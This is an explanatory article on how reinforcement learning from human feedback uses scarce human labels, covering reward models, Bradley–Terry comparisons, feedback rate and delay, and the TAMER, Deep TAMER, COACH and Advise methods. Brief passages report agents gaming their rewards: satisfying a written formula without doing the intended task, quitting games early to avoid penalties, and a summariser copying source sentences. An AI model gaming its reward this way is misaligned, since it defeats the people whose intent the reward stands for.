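# Sample efficiency and human effort in learning from human feedback

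## How fast people give feedback and how fast machines learn from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's behaviour and an algorithm trains the system to earn better judgements. Researchers have used it on video games, robots, and language models, and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. In all of these uses, people give feedback much more slowly than computers can learn from it. A person needs a few seconds to watch two short clips and pick the better one, and much longer to read and compare two essays. In those few seconds, a computer can play through a hundred or even a thousand steps of a game and adjust a neural network many times. Because human judgements are slow and expensive by comparison, it matters a lot how many a method needs and what the computer does while waiting for them.

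### The learning loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its current situation (the state) at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy and is now usually a neural network. Every so often, the training algorithm updates the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the image on the screen (or the last few images), the actions are the moves of the player's character, and the reward is the score. The game is hard for a machine because long stretches of play earn no points.

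The aim is to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount on rewards that come late:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point received now.

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, for the finished response.

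Unlike games, most things people want done do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can try to write a formula for a clean table, but agents often satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognise good work they could not define.

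### Ratings, comparisons and corrections

A query is one request to a person for a judgement, and a label is one recorded judgement. The simplest label is a rating, where the person watches one piece of behaviour and marks it good or bad, or gives it a score. Ratings are hard to keep consistent because nothing fixes the scale. A person may rate a robot's first wobbly step as good, then rate a similar step as bad a few days later, when the robot can already walk.

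People can give feedback by choosing between two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring each one. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used choices because they found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. But a choice between two options carries little information and doesn't show how much better the preferred one was. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four texts at a time to get more information from the effort of reading each prompt.

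To correct an agent, a person takes over the controls when it is about to go wrong, or redoes the behaviour afterwards. A correction carries more information than a choice does, because it shows what the agent should have done. But the person has to be able to do the task, and often nobody can. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose remarks still help.

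Labels also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A judgement on every action would be easy to learn from, but giving so many would be very tedious. Judging a whole game once takes little effort, but the algorithm then has to work out which of thousands of actions led to that judgement. Comparisons usually use short clips, which fall between these extremes.

### Learning while nobody is watching

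Kaufmann and colleagues consider it impractical in most cases for a person to replace the score and reward the agent after each action. The person would have to respond at least once per episode (one complete run of the task), and learning would slow down while the agent waited for the answer. Christiano and colleagues had in mind systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At 40 hours a week, one person would need 25 weeks to watch 1,000 hours of play for a single training run.

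The usual remedy is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts the function until its output fits people's labels. The reward model can then score any number of new behaviours, much faster than people can, so the agent can keep training when no rater is available. New labels update the reward model, and the agent then trains on the revised scores. People never see nearly all of the agent's behaviour, but the reward model's scores allow that behaviour to help train the policy.

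*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step recipe for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Some methods skip the reward model and update the language model directly from the preferences.

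People remain necessary because the reward model's scores are guesses based on behaviour people have already judged. As training changes the policy, it may eventually produce behaviour unlike anything in the labelled set, and the scores can then be badly wrong. The natural remedy is for people to label the policy's current behaviour, but training is then slowed again by how long people take to give feedback.

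### From choices to rewards

A reward model has to output numbers, and a choice between two clips is not a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The probability that a person chooses A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

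Suppose the rewards in clip A sum to 2 and those in clip B sum to 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the probability of A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

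Only the choices are recorded, so training uses the formula in reverse to find rewards that make those choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the sum of −ln P over all labels, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The gradient on the reward difference is also larger for B, the more surprising choice, in the ratio 73 to 27. Each label gives information only about the two clips' total rewards, so it doesn't show which moment of clip A earned the extra point. It takes many comparisons to work that out.

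The formula assumes that people make mistakes when two clips are close in quality but almost never when one is far better. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

### Labels, steps and hours

"Sample efficiency" is ambiguous in this field because a sample can be a human judgement or a step in the environment. Label efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given number of human labels, while environment sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given number of environment steps. Suppose method X reaches a passing score with 500 labels and 10 million steps, and method Y reaches it with 2,000 labels and 1 million steps. X looks better in a simulator where steps are fast and nearly free, but Y might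 well be better on a physical robot arm, which moves in real time and wears out.

Human hours depend on how long each question takes to answer as well as on the number of labels. If method X's questions take a minute each and method Y's take five seconds, collecting 500 labels for X takes more than eight hours, while collecting 2,000 for Y takes less than three. Elapsed time, measured from the start of training to a usable policy, also includes computing and waiting.

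The supply of labels follows from a simple product:

labels = people × labels per person-hour × hours

A person who makes a comparison every 5 seconds, about the pace of the contractors in early experiments, produces 720 labels an hour. An agent that takes 20 steps a second takes 72,000 steps in the same hour, or 100 steps per label. Running ten copies of the simulator in parallel would raise this to 1,000 steps per label, and using ten raters as well would bring it back down to 100.

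Hiring is thus a reliable way to get more labels, but it saves much less time when each round of questions depends on the one before. Suppose a project has ten rounds of 720 comparisons, and the agent must train for two hours after each round before there is new behaviour to ask about. One rater needs an hour per round, so the project takes 10 × (1 + 2) = 30 hours. With ten raters, each round of questions takes six minutes and the project takes 21 hours. With 720 raters, answering one question each per round, it still takes slightly more than 20 hours, because the training sessions have to happen in order. In all three cases, the raters spend ten hours in total answering questions. Ten raters could answer all 7,200 questions in an hour at the start, but then every question would be about the behaviour of an untrained agent.

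The total number of labels poorly describes the feedback a learner gets because it leaves out rate and delay. The feedback rate is the number of labels that arrive per unit of time, and the feedback delay is the time between a behaviour and the moment the learner can use a label on it. Ten raters who work an eight-hour day and submit their answers at the end provide a high rate with a delay of up to eight hours. One rater who works at the same pace, but whose answers go straight into the training program, provides a tenth of the rate with a delay of seconds.

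Feedback also varies in quality, meaning how well the labels capture what people want from the system. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when they answered their own four-way questions, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Extra labels can average out random mistakes, but not a habit that the raters share. In the same project, the summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was faster.

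### When labels arrive and what the learner keeps

On-policy learning uses only experience that the current policy has just produced, then discards it after the update and gathers more. Off-policy learning can also use experience from earlier policies, which it stores in a replay buffer and learns from repeatedly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe on-policy training as usually more stable and off-policy training as needing less data. A replay buffer reduces the number of environment steps needed but does not by itself reduce the number of questions people must answer, although an algorithm can store and reuse human labels in much the same way.

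*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) names three schedules for collecting labels. With offline feedback, people judge the behaviour of the starting policy and finish labelling before policy training begins. With periodic feedback, people label in several large rounds, each time judging the policy produced by the previous round. With online feedback, labels keep arriving as the policy changes, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the reward model and the policy after each small batch.

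*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing RLHF for language models as offline. Periodic feedback is also common. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Llama 2, among others, typically repeated the process about once a week with fresh models and new human labels. Some researchers call this "batched on-policy" learning (*Direct Nash Optimization*, 2024) or "iterative RLHF" (*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, 2024). The rounds are large because updating a language model is expensive.

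Even online feedback involves some delay. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 queries waiting so that their labellers never ran out of work, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. One person giving 720 answers an hour would need nearly an hour and a half to work through 1,000 queries, and the policy may have changed by the time an answer comes back. The online set-up also made quality harder to control, because some of a careless worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model before anyone identified the worker. The researchers planned to use large batches in future.

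Because real raters are slow and expensive, many experiments replace them with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a known reward or a trained model. The simulated teacher of Christiano and colleagues always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Asghari and colleagues' teacher scores both responses with a reward model trained on real human feedback, converts the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and samples its answer from that. With scores of 2 and 1, it would pick the worse response 27% of the time. Simulated teachers are good for measuring label efficiency if real people would answer in roughly the same way. They also answer immediately and without fatigue, so these experiments show the effect of delay only if the experimenters add it.

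## Reusing live ratings: Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

Some early systems learned from live human ratings. A person watches the agent act, presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and sees the agent change during the session. The feedback delay is a few seconds at most, but labels are scarce because a session lasts minutes and nobody can rate everything the agent does. TAMER, an early example, learned from each rating once. Its successor, Deep TAMER, stores the ratings and learns from them many times, as does a competing method, Deep COACH. The two are based on different assumptions about what a rating means, which affects whether old ratings are still worth learning from.

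### TAMER

*TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"; Knox and Stone, 2008) trains an agent entirely from a person's ratings, without any score from the game. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the rating the trainer would give for action a in state s, and at each step it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. When a real rating h arrives, the algorithm computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a), adjusts the function's weights slightly to reduce it, and discards the rating. When no rating arrives, it leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

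The agent chooses its next action using only the rating that Ĥ, its reward model, predicts for that action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner also adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009) justify this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* by noting that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who sees a Tetris piece leave a hole knows that it will cause trouble later and can mark the move as bad right away. The agent then doesn't have to work out which of its many past moves lost the game.

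Nine people trained Tetris agents in the 2009 experiments. After two practice runs per trainer, the agents cleared 66 lines on average in their third game. A reinforcement-learning agent from the earlier literature took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods started slowly but eventually cleared far more lines. A genetic algorithm cleared almost nothing in its first 500 games but more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

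A Tetris agent makes less than one move per second, so the trainer can rate moves one by one. Knox and Stone also had 19 people train agents for Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. That agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person reacts to one action, it has taken several more. TAMER therefore assumes a probability distribution over the trainer's reaction time, with zero probability for times below 0.2 seconds. It weights each recent action by the probability that the trainer meant the rating for it.

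### How Deep TAMER learns from a rating

TAMER used a linear model in these experiments, which works only if someone has already reduced the game to a short list of useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network instead, so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. The player moves a character up or down, throws the ball, and can make the ball spin once on its way to the pins. The agent takes about 20 steps per second.

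For each pair of a rating and a recent step, Deep TAMER minimises a weighted squared loss:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

If the step lasted from time t₁ to t₂ and the rating came at t₃, the weight w is the probability that the trainer's delay was between t₃ − t₂ and t₃ − t₁. Warnell and colleagues assume that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely. Since a step takes 0.05 seconds and the window is 3.8 seconds long, each rating applies to 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. The algorithm ignores steps outside the window.

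Most of those 76 steps had nothing to do with the trainer's opinion. If the trainer gives +1 for a strike, the update also raises the predictions for steps at which the ball was rolling. These errors shrink as ratings accumulate, because the squared loss pulls each prediction towards the weighted average of the ratings that similar steps have received. A rolling ball comes before both good and bad ratings, so its prediction ends up somewhere in the middle, while a throw from a good position mostly comes before good ratings and gets a higher prediction.

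The original TAMER loss instead compared the rating with the weighted sum of the predictions over the whole window. For example, if two steps each have a weight of 0.5 and the rating is 1, predictions of 2 and 0 fit perfectly under the old loss, because their weighted sum is 1. Under the new loss, the rating pulls both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues suspected that this was closer to what trainers mean, though they didn't test it separately.

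Two successive greyscale images of 160 × 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, and a network that reads them has too many weights to learn from fifteen minutes of ratings. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without human feedback. They let an agent play at random in a simulator and used the images to train an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image and another reconstructs it. The encoder has 76,035 weights and reduces the images to 100 numbers. It stays fixed during the live session, and the ratings train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions. By a rough count, this small network has about 2,000 weights.

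### The feedback replay buffer

Even 2,000 weights are a lot to learn from one session, in which a trainer typically gives on the order of 1,000 ratings. Deep TAMER therefore keeps every rating in a feedback replay buffer, together with the steps in that rating's window, and updates the network on two occasions:

- When the trainer gives a new rating, the algorithm immediately makes one update from that rating and the steps in its window.
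- Every 10 steps, whether or not the trainer has done anything, it draws several past ratings at random from the buffer and makes one update from those.

Warnell and colleagues observed about one rating per 25 steps. In 100 steps, or five seconds of play, the network therefore gets about 4 updates from new ratings and 10 more from the buffer, which require no extra work from the trainer.

At these rates, a 15-minute session has 18,000 steps, 720 ratings and 1,800 updates from the buffer. The paper doesn't report how many ratings each buffer update draws. If each update drew five, the buffer would supply 9,000 ratings in total, and the algorithm would reuse each rating about 12 times on average, with early ratings reused more often than late ones.

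Replaying a rating can help even though it adds no new information about what the trainer wants. One small update often won't change which action has the highest predicted rating, and until that changes, the agent behaves as before. Knox and Stone had already noticed that with few ratings and small steps, TAMER's predictions might never get near the trainer's ratings, but they pointed out that the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. Extra updates bring the predictions closer to the ratings and should correct a wrong ranking sooner.

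Warnell and colleagues included the immediate update so that every rating would affect the agent at once. If the algorithm only drew from the buffer, a new rating might go unused for a long time, and the trainer would see no response to it.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER and nine with the original TAMER. Each trainer first played two games of Bowling to set a personal score, then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes.

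The average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes. By the end, it had also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study, and 6 of the 9 agents played better than the person who trained them. In the same time, neither the TAMER agents nor two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods trained on the game's score learned anything useful. Those two methods do badly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, and several methods of this kind had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

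The trainers could tell when a throw was better than their own by counting the pins that fell. Their scores also weren't very hard to beat, since they had only played two games each. The 15 minutes exclude the practice session and encoder training, which needed a simulator but no human labels.

The results depended on the assumed delay. In a smaller comparison, eight people trained agents with a distribution Knox and Stone had suggested for TAMER, which puts most of the probability on delays of around half a second. Those agents did worse. The trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform window puts about 53% of its weight on delays in that range, while the distribution from TAMER puts less than 1% there. The right window depends on the task as well as on human reflexes, so a fast button press would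 need a different one.

We can't tell from this study how much the feedback replay buffer helped, because Deep TAMER differed from the TAMER baseline in its neural network, its loss and its number of updates. Warnell and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to its linear model, which probably couldn't have learned from these images however many times it was trained on each rating. They didn't test the buffer by comparing Deep TAMER with an otherwise identical copy that made only the 4 updates per 100 steps from new ratings. They also tested only one game and did no further search for good settings, because human training sessions are hard to arrange.

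### Ratings that depend on the agent's skill

Deep TAMER assumes that a rating of an action in a given situation stays valid. If a throw from the edge of the lane was bad in the first minute, it is still bad in the tenth, so the algorithm can keep learning from the same rating. But Knox and Stone had already suspected in 2009, though they had not tested it, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. This would make the trainer's actual ratings a "moving target" for the agent's predictions.

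MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an experiment on this question. They hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The researchers told participants how good their dog already was and showed them an example of each kind of behaviour. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward).

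The participants' ratings had no effect on the dog, which the researchers had programmed in advance to walk to the goal three times. Every group saw an alright third walk, but one group saw two bad walks before it, another saw two alright ones, and the last saw two good ones. If people rated actions by a fixed standard, all three groups would have given similar ratings for the first step of the third walk.

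| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog is improving) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (the dog is steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (the dog is getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

The group with the improving dog gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. So people were willing to reward a detour if the dog had previously walked through the green, and punished it otherwise.

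MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so it is positive when the action is expected to earn more than the current policy would, even if a much better action is available.

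The experiment fits this model only loosely. If a dog always makes the same detour, the detour is no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so its advantage is zero. But the participants with the steady dog gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have cared both about progress and about how far the dog still was from the behaviour they wanted. The labels "bad", "alright" and "good" may also have influenced them.

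### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has no learned critic because the person's ratings take its place. Its basic update is

change in policy weights = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

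Here f is the rating, α is a small step size, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes the action more likely. A positive rating moves them in that direction, and a negative rating moves them in the opposite direction. If the trainer gives no rating, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction time by shifting each rating back a fixed number of steps. It also applies ratings to earlier actions by keeping an eligibility trace, a running sum of past gradients in which older ones count for less. In tests on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the shift was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three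 simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer had to build up from parts.

They also found a case in which praise made TAMER worse. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and the rewards added up to a high predicted rating. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. If TAMER had predicted ratings of 5 for staying still and 3 for driving forward, a rating of 1 would lower the prediction for staying still and could bring it below 3. COACH doesn't have this problem because any positive rating makes an action more likely.

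In a simulated comparison, each method did best with the kind of rating it was designed for. MacGlashan and colleagues had a program rate an agent that had to cross a small grid, and ran each combination of method and rating rule 99 times. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the program rated actions by a fixed standard, but COACH did best when it rated them by their advantage over the agent's current policy. In that second case, TAMER's median run nearly caught up after about 10 episodes, but 29% of its runs had not improved at all after 100.

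In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH can learn the wrong policy because it leaves out the discount factor γ, and so treats rewards in the distant future as if they mattered as much as immediate ones. In their example, going left earns about 14 in total but takes longer, while going right earns about 10 at once. Going right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left. Their variant, E-COACH (for "episodic COACH"), multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges whether the trainer rates the immediate reward of an action, its agreement with a target policy, or its advantage. The proofs assume a consistent trainer and guarantee only that the policy reaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, which may not be the best policy.

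### How an old rating goes stale

If people do rate actions by their advantage, a stored rating can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions, which we can value at 1 (poor), 2 (decent) and 3 (best).

| Agent's usual action | V | Advantage of the decent action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Decent | 2 | 0 | +1 |
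| Best | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Early in training, the agent almost always takes the poor action, and a trainer rates the decent one +1. Later the agent has learned the best action, and the same trainer would now rate the decent one −1. But the buffer still contains the +1, which pushes the agent back towards the decent action each time the algorithm draws it. The trainer's rating of the best action also falls from +2 to 0 as the agent learns it, so a trainer who has stopped giving feedback may be satisfied with the agent.

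Reuse thus makes policy-dependent ratings a bigger problem for Deep TAMER than for TAMER. TAMER discarded each rating after one update, so newer ratings could gradually overwrite the effect of older ones. Deep TAMER keeps every rating and samples from them at random. At 48 ratings a minute, the buffer holds 480 after ten minutes, only a tenth of them from the last minute. Updates from new ratings move the model toward the trainer's current standards, but they are only 4 of every 14 updates.

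### How Deep COACH stores and reweights ratings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which combines COACH with a neural network, a replay buffer and a pre-trained encoder that stays fixed during the session. The buffer stores windows of up to 10 steps, each ending at a step that the trainer rated. At every step of the game, the algorithm draws 16 windows, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies it by the rating at the end of the window, and updates the policy with the average. An action one step before the end of a window counts 0.35 times as much as the last action, and an action two steps before the end counts about 0.12 times as much.

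The policy has usually changed since the trainer gave a rating, so Deep COACH multiplies each stored action's gradient by a ratio:

probability of the action under the current policy / its probability when the agent took it

If the policy gave an action a probability of 0.5 when the agent took it and now gives it 0.1, the action counts for a fifth as much. This is importance sampling, a standard correction for learning from data from an earlier policy.

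The ratio corrects for changes in how often the agent takes an action, but it doesn't update the trainer's rating. In the example with three actions, the decent action becomes less likely as the agent learns the best one, so the old +1 gets a smaller weight. This reduces the damage, but the weighted rating is still positive, while the trainer would now rate the action −1. An action that has become more likely gets a ratio above 1, so its old rating counts for more, although a trainer who praises improvement would now give it little praise.

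Two other design choices weaken the correction. The theory behind it requires the agent to sample its actions according to the policy's probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching between actions. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and accept it to keep the agent's behaviour easy to follow. They also add a term that strongly favours policies with nearly equal probabilities, so that a few ratings are enough to change which action is most probable. With three actions, each probability stays near one third, so the ratios stay near 1 and the correction has little effect.

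### Deep COACH and Deep TAMER in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a 10 × 10 room in Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle. The agent saw only the game's images and could move forward, turn left or turn right. In one task it had to reach the block, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Two of the researchers did all the training, with five trials of the first task and three of the second. They slowed the game clock to a fifth of its normal speed so that they had time to react.

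Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 ratings. Most of the early ratings were negative, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. The original COACH, with a linear policy on top of the same encoder, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, and feedback could not correct it.

Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably within a few episodes, though it needed many ratings before its behaviour changed. It did worse at walking around the room, where it often stopped on the way and sometimes got stuck turning left and right in a loop. Arumugam and colleagues blame the overlapping windows, since praise for a left turn can also count towards the right turn just before it. Both agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH walked through the middle of the room after some unlucky draws from its buffer but nearly always recovered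 a few updates later, whereas Deep TAMER never recovered in some trials.

These results show that Deep COACH can learn simple behaviours from very few ratings from an expert. They are weaker evidence that it is better than Deep TAMER. The trainers had designed one of the two methods, knew which one they were using, and had tuned the settings informally. There were only eight trials per method. Deep COACH also updated from its buffer at every step, while Deep TAMER did so only at every tenth step, with one additional update for each new rating. This difference alone might explain why Deep TAMER responded so slowly at first.

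The setups in the two papers also differ too much to conclude that Deep COACH needs a tenth as many ratings. The 1,000 ratings in the Bowling study came from a game running at 20 steps per second, while the Minecraft trainers had more than a second for each step and only three actions to judge.

### What a rating means

The dog experiment is good evidence that people's ratings depend on what the agent did before. It used only one task and a pre-programmed dog, but its result fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves. A fixed standard doesn't explain that decline, though fatigue might. Because ratings can shift this way, an algorithm that assumes a fixed standard can go wrong, as when the TurtleBot unlearned a behaviour that its trainer had just praised.

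There is still a good case for treating ratings as judgments against a fixed standard, as TAMER does. Nine people who had no part in designing Deep TAMER trained successful agents with it in 15 minutes, with a buffer full of old ratings. Bowling may suit a fixed standard particularly well, since the number of fallen pins is on the screen and a strike is equally good at any level of skill. Like other reward models, TAMER's can also score actions that nobody has rated, whereas COACH has no reward model and learns only from actions near a rating.

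Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER could even learn from ratings that follow the advantage function, as long as its predictions are updated as the ratings change. This is because choosing the action with the highest advantage is a good way to improve on whatever the agent currently does. In their tests on a 10 × 10 grid, TAMER had difficulty with such ratings, though they describe the evidence from other experiments as more favourable. Keeping the predictions current is harder with a buffer that gives the first minute's ratings as much weight as the last minute's. Neither Deep TAMER nor Deep COACH limits the size of its buffer or samples recent ratings more often, although either change would be simple.

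Researchers still treat TAMER and COACH as different kinds of method. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as replacing the task's reward, and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy's gradient. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) assumes that people's standards change over time, so it compares ratings given within a short period. If a person rates one moment 0.3 and another 0.6 a few seconds later, it records that the person preferred the later moment. That comparison can remain valid after the person's standards rise, even if they would now give both moments lower ratings.

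## Experiments that change how often feedback arrives

Trainers usually give much more feedback at the start of a session than later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that several studies of TAMER found this pattern, and suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons. But an agent that learns fast may also receive few ratings because it needs few, so counting the ratings each agent received won't show how the feedback rate affects learning. For example, Deep TAMER's trainers gave about one rating per 25 steps, but nobody had asked them to keep to that rate or tested another.

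To learn more, experimenters have to change the feedback rate themselves. They can set it exactly if the teacher is a program, but with people they can only influence it by changing how the agent acts, what the screen shows, or when the system asks for help.

### A simulated teacher with adjustable frequency and accuracy

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used a simulated teacher that labels an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". The teacher has two settings: L, the probability that it labels an action, and C, the probability that a label is correct. The researchers marked the best action in every state by hand, and the teacher used their list to label the agent's play in two tiny games: Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost, and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards.

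Their learning algorithm, Advise, doesn't convert labels into rewards. It treats them as evidence about which action is best. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If it is the best action, the probability of those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ, and if it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(the action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

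where Δ is r − w, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. For a teacher with C = 0.8 and an action with Δ = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. Three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same answer as ten "right" and seven "wrong". If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 50% however many labels arrive.

Advise also assumes that each state has only one best action, so a "right" label for one action counts against the others. It then multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those the agent has learned from the game's score. If left has a 30% chance of being better than right based on the score, and an 80% chance based on the labels, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for left and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for right. Dividing each product by their sum gives left a 63% chance.

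Under the formula, a less accurate teacher has to give many more labels. When C is 0.8, the best action gains 0.6 net "right" labels per label on average, so it takes about 5 labels to reach Δ = 3. When C is 0.55, reaching 98% takes a Δ of 20, and the best action gains only 0.1 per label on average, so it needs about 200 labels. A teacher who labels a tenth as many actions takes ten times as long to give the same number of labels. Griffith and colleagues argue that any teacher with L above 0 and C different from 0.5 will eventually provide enough information to find the best policy, so in their model rarer feedback only delays learning.

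Each game had 500 runs of 300 episodes. In the table, 0 means the agent earned as much over those episodes as the same learner without a teacher, and 1 means it earned the highest possible total.

| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.22 |
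| Labels every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | 0.02 |

(The paper's own table swaps the settings of the 10% and 55% teachers, but its text and graphs make clear which results belong to which.)

Over ten actions, the teacher in the second row gives one correct label, while the teacher in the last row gives an average of 5.5 correct labels and 4.5 wrong ones. Both give one more correct label than wrong ones, but only the first teacher's agent learned noticeably faster than it would have alone. One label from a perfect teacher establishes whether an action is right. When the other teacher's labels for an action favor one answer by a single label, that answer is only 55% likely to be correct.

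Frequent but unreliable feedback badly hurt three other methods, which first turn the labels into numerical rewards. With the 55% teacher in Pac-Man, they scored −0.33, −0.47 and −2.87, so their agents would have done better without a teacher. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers tuned these methods' settings for a perfect teacher and kept them for the other cases. One of the three also beat Advise in Pac-Man with the 80% teacher, scoring 0.25 to Advise's 0.13.

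Advise requires an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the algorithm ignore nearly all the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare.

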